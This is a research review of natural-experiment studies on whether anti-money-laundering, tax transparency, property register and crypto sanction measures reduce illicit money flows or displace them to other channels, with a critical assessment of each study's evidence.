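Researchers in Colombia could observe the banks more clearly because they had data on deposits in each municipality. In 2008 the government ordered financial institutions to adopt SARLAFT, a system for managing the risk of being used to launder money. Earlier efforts had been weak. In 2005 the country's financial intelligence unit received only 36 reports that could start an investigation.

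*Drug Money and Bank Lending*, by Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams, uses cocaine seizures from before 2008 to identify municipalities with a lot of drug trafficking, and compares deposits there with deposits elsewhere. In the working paper, one standard deviation more trafficking lowered deposit growth by 1.2 percentage points, or about an eighth of its earlier average. The gap appeared only after 18 months, when prosecutors began to receive many more laundering cases, which suggests that criminals responded more to enforcement than to the rule itself.

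The loss of deposits then affected people who had nothing to do with drugs. Banks pool deposits from all their branches, so a bank that had relied on trafficking areas had less to lend everywhere. To separate this from a fall in demand for loans, Slutzky and colleagues compared banks lending in the same municipality at the same time, using only municipalities with little or no trafficking. The affected banks cut their lending more. For each standard deviation of exposure through their lenders, small firms' sales fell by a further 9.3% and their financial debt by a further 24.3%.

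As evidence about displacement, the study has the opposite weakness to the Caribbean one. It measures the fall in the targeted channel but not where the missing money went. Traffickers may have kept it as cash, put it into businesses or property, or sent it abroad. They may also have deposited it at a bank in a quieter municipality, which would make the rule look more effective than it was. Some of the missing deposits may have been legal, since de-risking also drives out lawful customers.

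In the published version (2026), Slutzky and colleagues also use satellite data on night-time lights, which reflect both formal and informal economic activity. They find no sign that activity shifted between the two, which makes it less likely that the sales lost by small firms went to unregistered competitors. The data aren't a good test of where the drug money went, because they can't detect stored cash.

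The working paper also reports that the number of firms fell in municipalities that lost bank lending. This is compatible with the Caribbean result, in which tighter rules led to more businesses. These municipalities had little trafficking, and front companies would more likely have opened near the traffickers.

Slutzky and colleagues also quote United Nations figures which suggest that traffickers still had plenty of money to put somewhere. Colombia produced an estimated 1,379 tonnes of cocaine in 2017, 31% more than a year earlier. Only three of its 32 departments were free of coca, down from eight in 2008. Many things affect how much coca farmers grow, so these figures can't show what would have happened without the rule. The displacement rate could have been close to 100%, or considerably lower if traffickers hoarded cash they could not spend.

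### American enforcement after 2012

US authorities began to punish banks much more severely for AML failures in 2012. A small bank in Delaware lost its charter that November, and HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion in December. Compliance is especially expensive for small banks relative to their size, because a monitoring system costs about the same however many customers it covers. In one industry survey, AML compliance cost large banks an average of 0.08% of assets and small banks 0.83%.

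In *The Weight of Compliance* (2026), Ağca, Slutzky and Zeume compared drug trafficking counties, identified by the same official designation that Colella and colleagues used, with other counties from 2010 to 2016. They reasoned that banks in drug trafficking counties face more laundering risk and therefore higher compliance costs. After 2012, small banks in these counties closed branches and lost deposits relative to small banks elsewhere, while large banks expanded. The total number of branches hardly changed. Large banks made more mortgage loans and more small-business loans under government programmes, roughly replacing the lending that small banks had withdrawn. There was no clear change in total lending, though home improvement loans increased.

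Yet the local economy seemed to improve. The number of businesses rose by about 1% relative to other counties, almost entirely because of small ones, and median asking prices for houses were about 5% higher. Ağca and colleagues attribute this to better lending, as large banks took over from small ones while the total amount of credit stayed the same. Large banks lend by standard criteria and usually against collateral or a government guarantee, while some of the small banks that retreated may have been poor at choosing borrowers.

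The explanation is reasonable but hard to test, because nobody can observe lending quality directly. If banks had become better at choosing borrowers, one might expect fewer delinquencies and defaults. Ağca and colleagues found no significant change in either among mortgages, although their loan-level data came only from Maryland.

As in the Caribbean study, drug trafficking areas saw more small businesses and a stronger property market. Employment and wages in small firms fell, which could mean that some of the new firms were fronts with few real staff. Ağca and colleagues think the new firms may instead have started small and paid less. They acknowledge that criminals may have moved money from banks into property, particularly since title companies did not yet have to identify the owners behind cash purchases. But prices rose most in the poorer parts of these counties, and they argue that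 launderers usually prefer expensive homes. This argument is suggestive at best, since a launderer who wants to avoid attention might well choose ordinary houses.

Two other results are stronger evidence against displacement out of the banks. Deposits in drug trafficking counties rose relative to other counties. If criminals had withdrawn their money, deposits should have fallen, as they did in Colombia. Ağca and colleagues also examined cash-intensive industries, using a list from the same trade association as the Caribbean study. The number of businesses, employment and wages in these industries all fell, whereas front companies would normally have caused an increase.

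The two American results may both be right, because the reforms affected different parts of the laundering process. A restaurant that serves as a front still has to deposit its takings in an American bank. Tighter rules in Bermuda make the restaurant more attractive to launderers, but stricter checks by the local bank make it less attractive. Front companies are therefore a substitute for offshore accounts and a complement to domestic ones. This would explain why cash businesses grew after one reform and shrank after the other, though neither team tested it directly.

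The Caribbean study runs to 2015, so its later years include the American crackdown, which complicates the comparison. Its estimate of the extra growth in drug trafficking areas is an average over every year from 2009, so part of it could come from whatever caused the growth that Ağca and colleagues found after 2012. But much of the Caribbean effect appeared before 2012, so the crackdown can't explain that part.

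Money may also have moved from small banks to large ones. Ağca and colleagues mention the theory that prosecutors consider some banks "too big to jail". A large bank that does not fear prosecution might accept customers whom a small bank would refuse. Deposits at large banks grew, which is consistent with this, but most of the added deposits surely belonged to lawful customers who followed the branches. Large banks also have better monitoring technology, so a criminal who moved to one might be easier to catch.

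### FATF evaluations and international trade

The three earlier studies each look at one country or region. *No Country for Dirty Money* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) uses the fact that FATF evaluates countries in different years to compare changes in countries that had already been evaluated with changes in countries that were still waiting. The comparison is fair if the order of evaluations is unrelated to how trade or crime would have developed anyway. Governments also know in advance that the assessors are coming, so some may tighten their rules early, which would make the measured effect smaller than the true effect.

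Stronger AML policies reduced trade between pairs of countries by about 4%, mainly in goods prone to trade-based laundering. Foreign direct investment rose by 8%. Detected laundering cases rose by 37%, although that figure differs somewhat between versions of the paper. Fracassi and colleagues found no measurable effect on fraud, drug trafficking or human trafficking.

Trade in the goods that launderers favour fell when bank checks became stricter, which doesn't fit FATF's prediction that launderers would turn to trade as other controls improved. If the stricter checks had simply pushed money into false invoices, trade in these goods should have grown.

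One reason may be that the evaluations cover much more than banks, including company ownership and cash couriers, so a country that prepares for them tightens several channels at once. Laundering through trade also needs banks, because somebody has to pay the invoice. If the bank questions the payment, the false shipment loses its purpose, so trade and bank accounts would be complements.

Lawful trade probably fell as well. If every lost dollar had been criminal, at least 4% of trade between these countries must have been laundering beforehand, which is a lot for a single channel. Banks that fear penalties may refuse to finance whole categories of goods, and honest exporters of those goods lose sales too. A fall in lawful trade would also explain why the drop was smaller where trading partners' AML policies had become more similar, since matching rules mean less paperwork for firms. A launderer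 would instead want a partner with laxer rules.

Laundering could even have increased without the figures showing it. Trade statistics record what traders declare, and launderers can declare too little as well as too much. If an exporter declares goods worth $100 as worth $60, the buyer receives $40 in unrecorded value, and measured trade falls by $40. A shift towards under-declaring would therefore look like a decline in trade. Researchers would need to examine prices and quantities as well as total values to rule this out.

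The rise in foreign investment is also open to interpretation. It probably happened mainly because investors trust a country more once it has stronger rules. But buying a foreign company is also a way to move money across a border, and the investment total doesn't separate purchases made for that purpose from ordinary investment.

Fracassi and colleagues see removing weak links from the international system as one of the main benefits of common standards. They also suggest that small or poor countries may be unable to afford the fixed costs of compliance, much as small American banks struggled with theirs. If so, gaps will tend to remain in those countries, and launderers willing to move their money abroad will still have somewhere to send it.

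Like seizures, the 37% rise in detected cases can't show whether laundering increased or decreased. The lack of any effect on fraud and trafficking is some evidence against the idea that AML rules deter crime. Ağca and colleagues also found no change in local crime after the American crackdown, but their data cover offences such as murder, robbery and theft, not drug dealing. However, counts of offences don't measure profits, so these studies would find no effect if a trafficker sold as much cocaine as before but kept less of the proceeds.

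## Natural experiments with tax reporting and property ownership rules

Researchers studying bank rules struggled to measure both the money leaving one channel and the money arriving in another. Money hidden from tax authorities leaves better records. Much of it sits in ordinary bank accounts, and banks in many tax havens report the total deposits of each country's residents, though not their names. Land registers show which company owns a building, even when they don't show who owns the company. Because governments signed tax agreements at different times, researchers can compare hundreds of pairs of countries instead of relying on one reform.

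Tax evaders may not behave like drug traffickers. Many evaders earned their money lawfully, so they can declare it, pay the tax and a penalty, and keep the rest. Traffickers cannot, which suggests that a larger share of drug money would move elsewhere when a channel closes. But evaders can also move their money more easily, because they can tell a new bank truthfully where it came from, while a trafficker may be holding cash that no bank will accept. Tax studies are therefore a better guide to criminals whose money is already in the financial system, such as corrupt officials with offshore companies, than to drug dealers holding cash.

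### Treaties with tax havens

Until 2008, most tax havens refused to share bank information with foreign tax authorities. In April 2009 the G20, a group of large economies, threatened them with sanctions. A haven could satisfy the G20 by signing 12 information-sharing treaties, and havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year. Almost a third of these treaties were with other havens, which counted toward the 12 but did not help the countries that were losing tax revenue.

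The treaties were also weak. A tax authority could ask about a person it already had good reason to suspect, but could not request a list of its residents' accounts. Between 2006 and 2010, the United States made only 894 requests under its more than 80 treaties. In 2008, a single Swiss bank admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, studied how depositors responded to treaties between havens and depositors' home countries. They used confidential quarterly data from the Bank for International Settlements on deposits in 13 havens, broken down by the depositor's country, from the end of 2003 to the middle of 2011. For example, the data showed how much French residents held in Switzerland before and after the two countries amended their treaty in August 2009. They compared these changes with the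 changes for pairs of countries that had no treaty.

On average, a treaty reduced deposits by about 11%. Multinational companies also keep cash in havens and have no reason to fear these treaties. If tax evaders own about half of the deposits, as Johannesen and Zucman assume, evaders withdrew about 22% of their money. They left the rest in place, which may have been a reasonable gamble given how few requests tax authorities made.

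The money that did move went mostly to other havens. After the French-Swiss agreement, the wealth manager of one of France's richest people suggested moving $160 million from undeclared Swiss accounts to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to exchange information with France. The money returned to France only after recordings of the discussions became public.

Johannesen and Zucman found the same pattern across countries. They estimated what happened to a country's deposits in other havens each time it signed one more treaty:

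| Havens that might receive the money | Change in deposits |
|---|---|
| All other havens | +0.6% |
| Havens with a treaty with the depositor's country | No clear change |
| Havens without such a treaty | +1.2% |
| Havens without such a treaty and outside the EU savings tax scheme | +1.8% |

Since 2005, havens participating in the EU scheme had taxed the interest that EU residents earned there. Hong Kong, Singapore, the Bahamas and Bahrain did not take part. The percentages are small because money leaving one haven spreads across many others.

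Johannesen and Zucman do not calculate a displacement rate, but these results allow a rough estimate. Suppose French residents hold 100 units in havens, 10 of them in a haven that now signs a treaty with France. In the analysis that weights treaties by the deposits they cover, that haven loses about 14% of its French deposits, or 1.4 units. French deposits in the other havens rise by about 1.2%, or 1.1 units. The displacement rate is therefore 1.1/1.4, or roughly 80%. But the statistical uncertainty about the rise alone would allow any rate from about zero to 170%. The calculation also applies the same average percentage to large and small havens.

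The totals also suggest a high rate of displacement. Deposits across 18 havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011, while those in individual havens rose or fell substantially. Deposits grew by 60% in Cyprus, which signed only two treaties that met the international standard, and fell by 15% in Guernsey, which signed 19.

Some of the displaced money went to country pairs without a treaty, which served as the comparison group. But each of these pairs gained only a little, and the estimated effect of a treaty hardly changed when Johannesen and Zucman allowed for the shift. They also checked deposits that banks hold with other banks, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion. Treaties had no effect on those deposits, so the cooperative havens were not losing business of every kind. The evidence about where the money went is weaker. When they allowed for everything that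 affected a particular haven or depositor country in a given year, they still found a modest effect of treaties but could no longer detect the shift.

Some depositors hold their accounts through companies, which are counted as the owners in the data. If a French resident's Panamanian company has a Swiss account, the deposit counts as Panamanian. Almost a quarter of all deposits in havens belonged on paper to residents of other havens. These deposits also fell when the haven where they were held signed treaties, possibly by more than deposits in people's own names, so the 11% figure may understate the response.

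Few evaders seem to have declared their money instead. In 2011 French residents declared only about 10% of the interest they earned in Switzerland. The declared share had risen across the EU since 2006, but no faster in countries that had signed a treaty with Switzerland. Governments reported collecting an extra €14 billion from offshore account holders between 2009 and 2011. Johannesen and Zucman calculate that this corresponds to about $350 billion of newly declared assets, or 6% of the roughly $6 trillion that households held in havens.

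### Automatic reporting and the gap for property

In 2014 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, designed a much stricter system called the Common Reporting Standard. Each participating country's tax authority sends information about foreigners' accounts to their home countries every year, without waiting for a request. More than 100 countries were taking part by 2022, so moving money to another haven no longer works as well. The standard also covers accounts held through companies, which makes hiding behind a company less effective.

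Evasion appears to have fallen as a result. The Shift News' *Latest global tax evasion report highlights positive changes, setbacks and unaddressed issues* (2023) describes a report in which the EU Tax Observatory, a research centre, concluded that offshore tax evasion by wealthy people had shrunk overall, largely because of automatic exchange. Yet Faye, Godar and colleagues found in *Global Offshore Wealth, 2001–2023* (2025) that offshore wealth had stayed roughly stable relative to world output. Both findings can be true, since people can keep money offshore and declare it. Stable deposits after 2009 suggested displacement mainly because there was little evidence that people had declared them.

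The new standard left a large gap because it covered financial assets but not property. A tax evader could sell shares held in a Swiss account and buy a London flat through an offshore company, and no bank would have to report the flat. Bomare and Le Guern Herry (2025) conclude in *Avoiding Transparency through Offshore Real Estate* that offshore investors switched from financial assets to British property.

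*Will we ever be able to track offshore wealth?* (Bomare and Le Guern Herry, 2022), an earlier version of the study, uses the British land registry's records of purchases by foreign companies, about 90% of which come from tax havens. The registry did not name the people behind these companies, so Bomare and Le Guern Herry used leaks such as the Panama Papers to find out which havens people from different countries tend to use. According to the EU Tax Observatory's summary of the same title, they classed a haven as highly exposed if more than 75% of its company owners came from countries that adopted the standard early.

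For 14 years, companies from more and less exposed havens had bought British property at similar rates. Soon after the new standard, companies from the more exposed havens began buying at a higher rate than the others. Bomare and Le Guern Herry also identified the ultimate owners in almost 4% of purchases, and found that people from participating countries had increased their buying more than others. Many were British residents, so part of what looked like foreign investment in London was British money.

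Bomare and Le Guern Herry estimate that investors put between £16 billion and £19 billion into property in England and Wales between 2013 and 2016 because of the Common Reporting Standard. That is about a sixth of the £109 billion of property that foreign companies held there in January 2018. Extrapolating worldwide, they estimate that 24% to 27% of the financial wealth that left tax havens because of the standard went into property.

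The 24% to 27% displacement rate covers only one receiving channel. Some of the remaining money moved to the United States or into other arrangements outside the standard, and some owners declared theirs, so the full displacement rate is higher by an unknown amount. The global figure is also much less certain than the British one, because Bomare and Le Guern Herry had to extrapolate from a single market that is unusually popular with foreign investors and take the total outflow from other people's studies. Even in Britain, the registry gave a price for only 36% of purchases, and they had to predict the rest. The amount has also changed between versions, from roughly $24 billion to $29 billion in the 2022 version, at the exchange rates of the time, to up to $45 billion in a 2024 version, according to work that cites it, so the size of the effect is less well established than its direction.

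Letting tax evaders come forward with little or no penalty may reduce displacement. Norway's amnesty charged no penalties, and many more people came forward around 2014. Britain charged penalties and had no such peak, and Bomare and Le Guern Herry suspect that British evaders bought property instead. Governments can offer amnesties to tax evaders much more readily than to drug traffickers.

Like property, art collections and superyachts can escape reporting, according to ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists. Even for financial assets, the duty to report may not fall on the bank that holds them. *When Bankers Become Informants* (2025) examines one bank's clients from participating countries and finds that, for about 81% of their wealth, the duty fell instead on intermediaries such as investment advisers and trust managers. Some of these were closely held firms with a weaker incentive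 to be truthful.

### The American property reporting orders

In the United States, criminals could buy homes anonymously by using a company and paying without a mortgage, because mortgage lenders had to check their customers but estate agents and lawyers generally did not. In January 2016 FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau, issued orders to title insurers, which protect buyers against flaws in their legal ownership. Insurers in Manhattan and Miami-Dade had to identify the owners of companies that bought expensive homes in cash. The orders took effect that March, and by 2018 FinCEN had extended them to twenty more counties and lowered the price thresholds. Only law enforcement could see the reports.

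Two teams evaluated these orders using data from the property company Zillow and reached conflicting conclusions. Hundtofte and Rantala (2018), in *Anonymous Capital Flows and U.S. Housing Markets*, found that corporate cash purchases fell by about 70% overall and 95% in Miami-Dade. Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi (2022), in *The impact of beneficial ownership transparency on illicit purchases of U.S. property*, found no lasting change in the number, total value or share of such purchases.

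Collin and colleagues attribute the collapse mainly to a mistake in identifying which buyers were companies. Once they corrected it, they found little sign of an effect. If a database stops labelling some company buyers as companies at about the time of an order, recorded corporate purchases will fall sharply even though the same companies are still buying homes. The 70% figure was also surprisingly large, because it would mean that most corporate cash buyers wanted to hide from law enforcement, when landlords and ordinary investors use companies too.

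Hundtofte and Rantala also had fewer years of data than Collin and colleagues, who covered 2014 to 2019. In a short study, a temporary pause can look like a lasting fall. Collin and colleagues found hints that the first orders had affected Miami and Manhattan, but these disappeared when they compared corporate cash purchases with other sales in the same areas. Collin and colleagues' explanation of the disagreement is convincing, although they are one of the two sides in it.

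Weak enforcement makes it plausible that the orders had no effect, though it can't explain why two teams disagreed about them. Title insurers may have complied only partly, and nobody checked whether the ownership information was correct. By 2022 the authorities had not publicly linked any seizure or criminal investigation to the reports. Alternatively, the orders may have deterred launderers, but there were too few launderers to affect the totals. Collin and colleagues think this less likely, because journalists and an internal FinCEN evaluation found that a lot of suspicious money was still reaching the targeted counties.

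Collin and colleagues also looked for attempts to evade the orders. Buyers trying to stay below the reporting threshold should have produced an unusual number of sales just under it. Sales in New York bunch this way around a property tax threshold, and they reproduced that pattern in their data, but they found no bunching around the reporting thresholds. Nor did buyers switch to trusts, which the orders did not cover, or to mortgages from foreign or poorly behaved banks.

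This is weak evidence against displacement, because buyers who aren't worried about the first channel have no reason to look for another. Use of the targeted channel did not measurably fall, so a displacement rate can't be calculated.

FinCEN later wrote a nationwide rule that would have closed several of the gaps. It covered transfers of homes to trusts as well as companies, at any price, when no regulated lender was involved. The rule took effect on 1 March 2026, three months late, according to Dinsmore's *Texas Federal Court Vacates Nationwide Real Estate Reporting Rule*. A federal judge in Texas struck it down on 19 March. Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Issues Updated FAQs Following Vacatur of Residential Real Estate Reporting Rule* explains that the law allows FinCEN to require reports of suspicious transactions, and the judge found that it had not shown why every such cash purchase was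 suspicious. A judge in Florida had earlier upheld the rule, as Gibson Dunn's *FinCEN's Residential Real Estate Reporting Rule Vacated Nationwide* notes. After the Texas ruling, FinCEN told businesses that they did not currently have to file reports, according to Money Laundering News' *FinCEN's Residential Real Estate Rulemaking Vacated* (2026). FinCEN appealed on 11 May.

Separately, nearly two dozen states have sued to reverse the Treasury's decision to exempt most companies from reporting their owners, according to Law360's *AGs Sue To Block Treasury Rule Ending Shell Co. Reporting*. For now, researchers cannot use the United States to test what happens when a strict national rule covers both companies and property.

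### Britain's register of overseas owners

The British government promised in 2016 to make overseas companies reveal who owned their British property, but did not legislate until Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Parliament passed the law in just over two weeks. The register opened in August 2022, and companies that already owned property had until the end of January 2023 to name anyone with at least 25% of the voting rights. Unlike the American reports, the register is public. The requirement to register is also difficult to ignore, because an overseas company that has not registered cannot obtain legal title to property it buys.

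*The End of Londongrad?* (Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi, 2025) compared property purchases by companies from tax havens with purchases by companies from other foreign countries. The researchers published their analysis plan before looking at any post-invasion data, so they could not choose a method to get a striking result. After the government announced the law, purchases from havens fell relative to the others and stayed lower. Owners did not rush to sell, but there were fewer new purchases to replace ordinary sales, so the number of properties held through havens fell by about 5% relative to the comparison group. Offshore companies own close to 200,000 properties in England and Wales, so 5% would be almost 10,000.

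The sanctions Britain was also imposing on Russians because of the war would not alone explain the decline in purchases. Purchases from the havens that Russians favour fell fastest, but the overall decline persisted when Collin and colleagues left those havens out. Over the longer term, purchases also fell from havens popular with people from other highly corrupt countries. The decline continued after August, when registration became a condition of legal title.

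Collin and colleagues found no evidence that suspicious British companies bought more property as haven companies bought less, as they should have if displacement had been complete and buyers had used the nearest substitute. This is the best evidence from the property market that a control can reduce illicit use of a channel without an equal rise in an obvious alternative. It also fits the economic model, in which criminals switch only if the alternative is good enough. British companies have had to report their beneficial owners since 2016, which has made them less attractive to someone who wants to stay anonymous, even though nobody checked the information carefully.

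The finding still does not rule out full displacement, because a buyer who gave up on London could have bought in another country or kept the money in a bank, and British records would not show either. Tax Justice Network's *Beneficial ownership of real estate around the world 2026* (2026) finds that only a small group of countries give the public free, centralized online access to property ownership information, so buyers still have many less transparent markets to choose from. Some buyers may also have switched to foreign companies based outside the haven group, which would have inflated the measured effect.

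House prices show no sign of a large withdrawal of money. Malta's financial intelligence unit, the FIAU, notes in *Money Laundering in the Real Estate Sector* (2026) that economic models mostly predict that laundering raises house prices, so a large outflow should lower them. Collin and colleagues found no clear change in prices in areas with a lot of offshore investment. But a 5% fall in holdings is probably too small to affect prices across a whole neighbourhood, so this result is compatible with a modest reduction in illicit investment.

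Many owners have kept their names off the register, partly because the law did not fully cover some arrangements, such as trusts. Holdings fell less in havens where more companies hid their owners. Collin and colleagues infer that people who could still hide had less reason to sell. This would also explain why the stock of property changed so little. The remaining 95% of the stock belongs partly to lawful owners with nothing to fear, and partly to owners who found a gap in the rules and so did not need to change channel.

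Collin and colleagues think the British law worked better than the American orders because Britain's register is public. Journalists and campaigners can search it, so an owner risks exposure even if the police do nothing. That is plausible, but Britain also applied its law nationwide and made registration a condition of ownership. A comparison of two countries can't separate these explanations. The role of public access matters in the European Union, where the Court of Justice has struck down unrestricted public access to ownership registers, partly because it saw too little evidence of a public benefit.

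### From London to Dubai and Hong Kong

If some of the money did leave Britain, it may have gone to other financial centres. The geographer Daniel Haberly and colleagues describe a shift in the networks of sanctioned people and companies from London towards Dubai and Hong Kong. This is consistent with displacement between jurisdictions and resembles the movement of deposits to the least cooperative havens after the tax treaties.

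The EU Tax Observatory's *Who owns offshore real estate?* summarises further evidence, from Janský and colleagues, that investors seek secrecy. When one of two financial centres became more secretive relative to the other, investors from third countries moved assets towards it, and they moved more when the gap in secrecy widened further. The effect seemed stronger for money from poorer countries, which may mean that more of that money was illicit.

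But a map of sanctioned networks can change without anyone moving, because governments keep adding people to sanctions lists. If the people they add in 2022 already had companies in Dubai, the average network will shift towards Dubai. Investigators may also find more companies in a city because they have started looking there.

Networks that did move may have had other reasons. Hong Kong was attracting offshore deposits long before the war in Ukraine. Johannesen and Zucman found that between 2007 and 2011 it gained deposits equal to about 2.5% of the total in all havens. Sanctions, the property register and the general growth of Asian finance could all have pushed networks in the same direction, and descriptive data can't separate their effects. Faye and colleagues found that Britain's share of the world's offshore wealth also rose between 2001 and 2023, so a retreat from London by sanctioned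 networks would run against the broader trend. That makes a specific cause more likely, but it doesn't show whether it was sanctions, the register or something else. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same owners over time and compare them with similar unsanctioned owners.

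## Blockchain records of sanctions and platform closures

Cryptocurrency leaves a more detailed trail than bank statistics or land registers. Bitcoin, Ethereum and most other cryptocurrencies run on a blockchain, a public ledger of every transfer, which anyone can download. Each entry gives the amount, the time, and the sending and receiving addresses, which work like account numbers. When the authorities close a service, researchers can watch its daily receipts fall and look for a rise at other services in the same week, measured in the same unit.

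### How researchers put names to addresses

The ledger doesn't contain names. Anyone can create a new address in seconds at no cost, and a large service may use millions of them. To identify owners, researchers make a small payment to a service and note which address receives it, or collect addresses from sellers' advertisements, sanctions lists and court papers. They then apply the same name to other addresses that seem to have the same owner. For example, a single Bitcoin payment can draw on several addresses. The payer normally needs the secret key to each one, so researchers assume that one person or company controls them all. Companies such as Elliptic and Chainalysis do this work commercially for banks, exchanges and police forces.

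Most addresses still have no label. For *Assessing the Impact of Sanctions in the Crypto Ecosystem*, Zola, Medina and Orduna (2024) gathered public labels for more than 38 million Bitcoin addresses belonging to almost 400 services and groups, only 2.9% of the addresses on the ledger in February 2024. Commercial firms have more labels but keep many of them private, so outsiders can't easily check their work.

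Blockchain analytics firms' estimates can differ widely. Elliptic calculates that the guarantee marketplace Xinbi has processed at least $24 billion (Reddick, 2026, *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy*), while TRM Labs puts the total above $36 billion (Muncaster, 2026, *OFAC Sanctions Chinese Scam Platform Xinbi Guarantee*). Part of the gap may come from how the firms count. TRM Labs' earlier analysis, *Xinbi Marketplace Remains Active with USD 17.9 Billion in Total Volume*, reported that Xinbi had received $8.9 billion. The total volume is about twice that amount, which is consistent with TRM Labs adding incoming and outgoing money together.

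Firms also revise their own figures. Elliptic estimated in January 2026 that a market called Tudou Guarantee had processed over $12 billion, according to The Hacker News' *Tudou Guarantee Marketplace* (2026). Later that year, Elliptic's co-founder, Tom Robinson, gave a total of $14.6 billion in *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. Tudou had closed in the meantime, so most of the increase probably came from addresses Elliptic had not previously linked to it.

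Some transactions never reach the ledger. When one customer of an exchange pays another, the exchange may only adjust its own books. When two people swap coins for cash, the ledger records the coins but not the cash. Guarantee marketplaces create a similar gap by giving customers wallets that the marketplace controls. According to TRM Labs, investigators then see mainly the marketplace's pooled transfers and little of what any one customer did.

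As in other channels, these gaps tend to hide where displaced money went. A sanctioned service is usually well known and thoroughly labelled, while its replacement may be new.

### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a mixer that runs as a set of smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain. Nobody can alter or switch off its core contracts. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 1 or 100 ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain), together with a code derived from a secret. To withdraw, the user proves that they know one of the secrets, without revealing which, and the contract pays the same amount to a new address. The more people use the mixer, the harder it is to link a withdrawal to its deposit. A random guess has a one in ten chance of being right if there are ten unclaimed deposits of the same size, and a one in 1,000 chance if there are 1,000.

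On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, alleging that people had laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) covers every Tornado Cash deposit and withdrawal on three blockchains up to June 2025. Before the sanctions, users averaged more than 3,800 deposits and 2,200 withdrawals a week on Ethereum, and weekly transactions on BNB Smart Chain often exceeded 4,000. Within a month of the sanctions, activity and the number of first-time users had both fallen by more than 90% on all three blockchains. The pools for the largest amounts emptied first, and the Ethereum pools together lost over two-thirds of their money within 18 months.

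Cryptocurrency prices had already been falling for months, so a general slump would not explain such a sharp break in the week of the sanctions. There was no technical reason either. The contracts still worked, but major wallet providers blocked the Tornado Cash website or displayed warnings, and some infrastructure companies refused to pass on its transactions. As big depositors withdrew, everyone else had fewer people to hide among, so they had a stronger reason to leave. Cristodaro and colleagues compare this to a bank run.

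The Treasury lifted the sanctions on 21 March 2025. The paper's abstract mentions a limited recovery, but its weekly figures show no clear rebound in deposits, withdrawals or new users over the following three months. That is a short period, and some people may still have been unsure of their legal position. A mixer with few users can also fail to recover because each potential user would rather wait until others have come back.

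The collapse of Tornado Cash does not show that laundering fell by the same amount. The data exclude copies of Tornado Cash, off-ledger swaps and private links between blockchains, and Cristodaro and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much mixing moved elsewhere. They also had no similar, unsanctioned mixer for comparison. They nevertheless conclude that the sanctions pushed activity towards less transparent venues, which is plausible but goes beyond their data.

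The 90% fall also combines lawful and criminal users. People who wanted privacy for lawful reasons had the most to lose by breaking sanctions, and probably left more readily than North Korean hackers. If 70 of every 100 users were lawful and all of them left, along with 20 of the 30 criminals, total use would fall by 90% but criminal use by only 67%.

### Bitcoin mixers and exchanges

Illicit addresses sent less money to mixers after the United States sanctioned Tornado Cash, Blender.io and Sinbad, according to a Chainalysis report cited in *Topological Analysis of Mixer Activities in the Bitcoin Network* (Zola, Medina and colleagues, 2025). Some former users of closed mixers moved to another mixer, YoMix, and the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organisation, built its own. If the total fell while some users migrated, the displacement rate among mixers was below 100%. But the paper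 gives no volumes, and money that left mixers could have gone to a different kind of service.

Many sanctioned people may not need a mixer. Zola and colleagues (2024) followed 43 people and companies whose Bitcoin addresses were on the US sanctions list. After the listing, 21 stopped receiving money at those addresses and 25 stopped sending it. Those sanctioned over illicit drugs had moved $120 million through their addresses before the listing and moved $8 million afterwards. For Russia-related sanctions, the volume dropped from $39 million to $162.

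These falls are less impressive than they look. The earlier figures cover an address's whole history, while the later ones may cover only a few months. More importantly, the study follows only the listed addresses, and a sanctioned person can open a new one immediately. If a listed address stops being used, its owner may have given up Bitcoin or merely switched to another address.

Zola and colleagues also found that, of the 340 labelled addresses that the sanctioned entities paid directly, 331 belonged to exchanges and only one to a mixer. They conclude that sanctioned entities prefer to convert their coins at an exchange. They cite research on 56 members of the Conti ransomware group, who used exchanges in 71% of transactions and mixers in 8%.

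The preference for exchanges is less certain than those percentages suggest, because the sanctioned entities also paid 3,668 unlabeled addresses. If a tenth of these belonged to mixers, mixer addresses would outnumber the known exchange addresses. Exchanges are also easier to label, because they are large and want customers to find them. The study shows that some sanctioned entities could still send funds to exchanges, even though many exchanges have to check their customers.

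People also use mixers and exchanges together. In Blender.io's transactions, Zola and colleagues (2025) often found that the largest source of money was one exchange address and the largest recipient was another. For customers who use both services this way, exchanges and mixers are complements, so stricter checks at exchanges could also reduce the use of mixers.

### From Huione to Tudou to Xinbi

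The best volume data come from guarantee marketplaces on Telegram. Huione Guarantee, part of a Cambodian conglomerate called Huione Group, opened in 2021. Sellers paid a deposit to advertise laundering services, stolen data and tools for fraud. Nearly all payments were in USDT, a dollar stablecoin issued by Tether. By Robinson's count in the RUSI commentary, Huione Guarantee handled at least $31 billion, compared with $216 million for Silk Road, an earlier online drug market.

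On 1 May 2025 FinCEN named Huione Group a primary money laundering concern, a step towards cutting it off from American banks. On 13 May Telegram removed thousands of channels belonging to Huione Guarantee and its competitor Xinbi. Huione announced that it was closing and told its sellers to move to Tudou. By late June, Huione's receipts were close to zero and Tudou's matched Huione's earlier level, according to Elliptic data reported in CryptoSlate's *Dark market activity on Telegram persists despite $27B Huione ban*. TRM Labs' *How Telegram’s Ban on Huione and Xinbi Has Reshaped the Guarantee Services* reported that Tudou's daily receipts had risen almost 70-fold. Xinbi rebuilt its channels within days, and its daily receipts rose by almost 90%.

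However, the same TRM Labs analysis reported that Huione still took in $30 million a day after the ban, the same as just before it. If that was right, the ban had not reduced Huione's trade, and Tudou's growth was new business rather than business displaced from Huione. TRM Labs later reported that Huione's volume had fallen by nearly 100%, in line with Elliptic's findings. Huione's sellers had kept their old wallets when they moved to Tudou, so TRM Labs may at first have counted some of Tudou's trade as Huione's.

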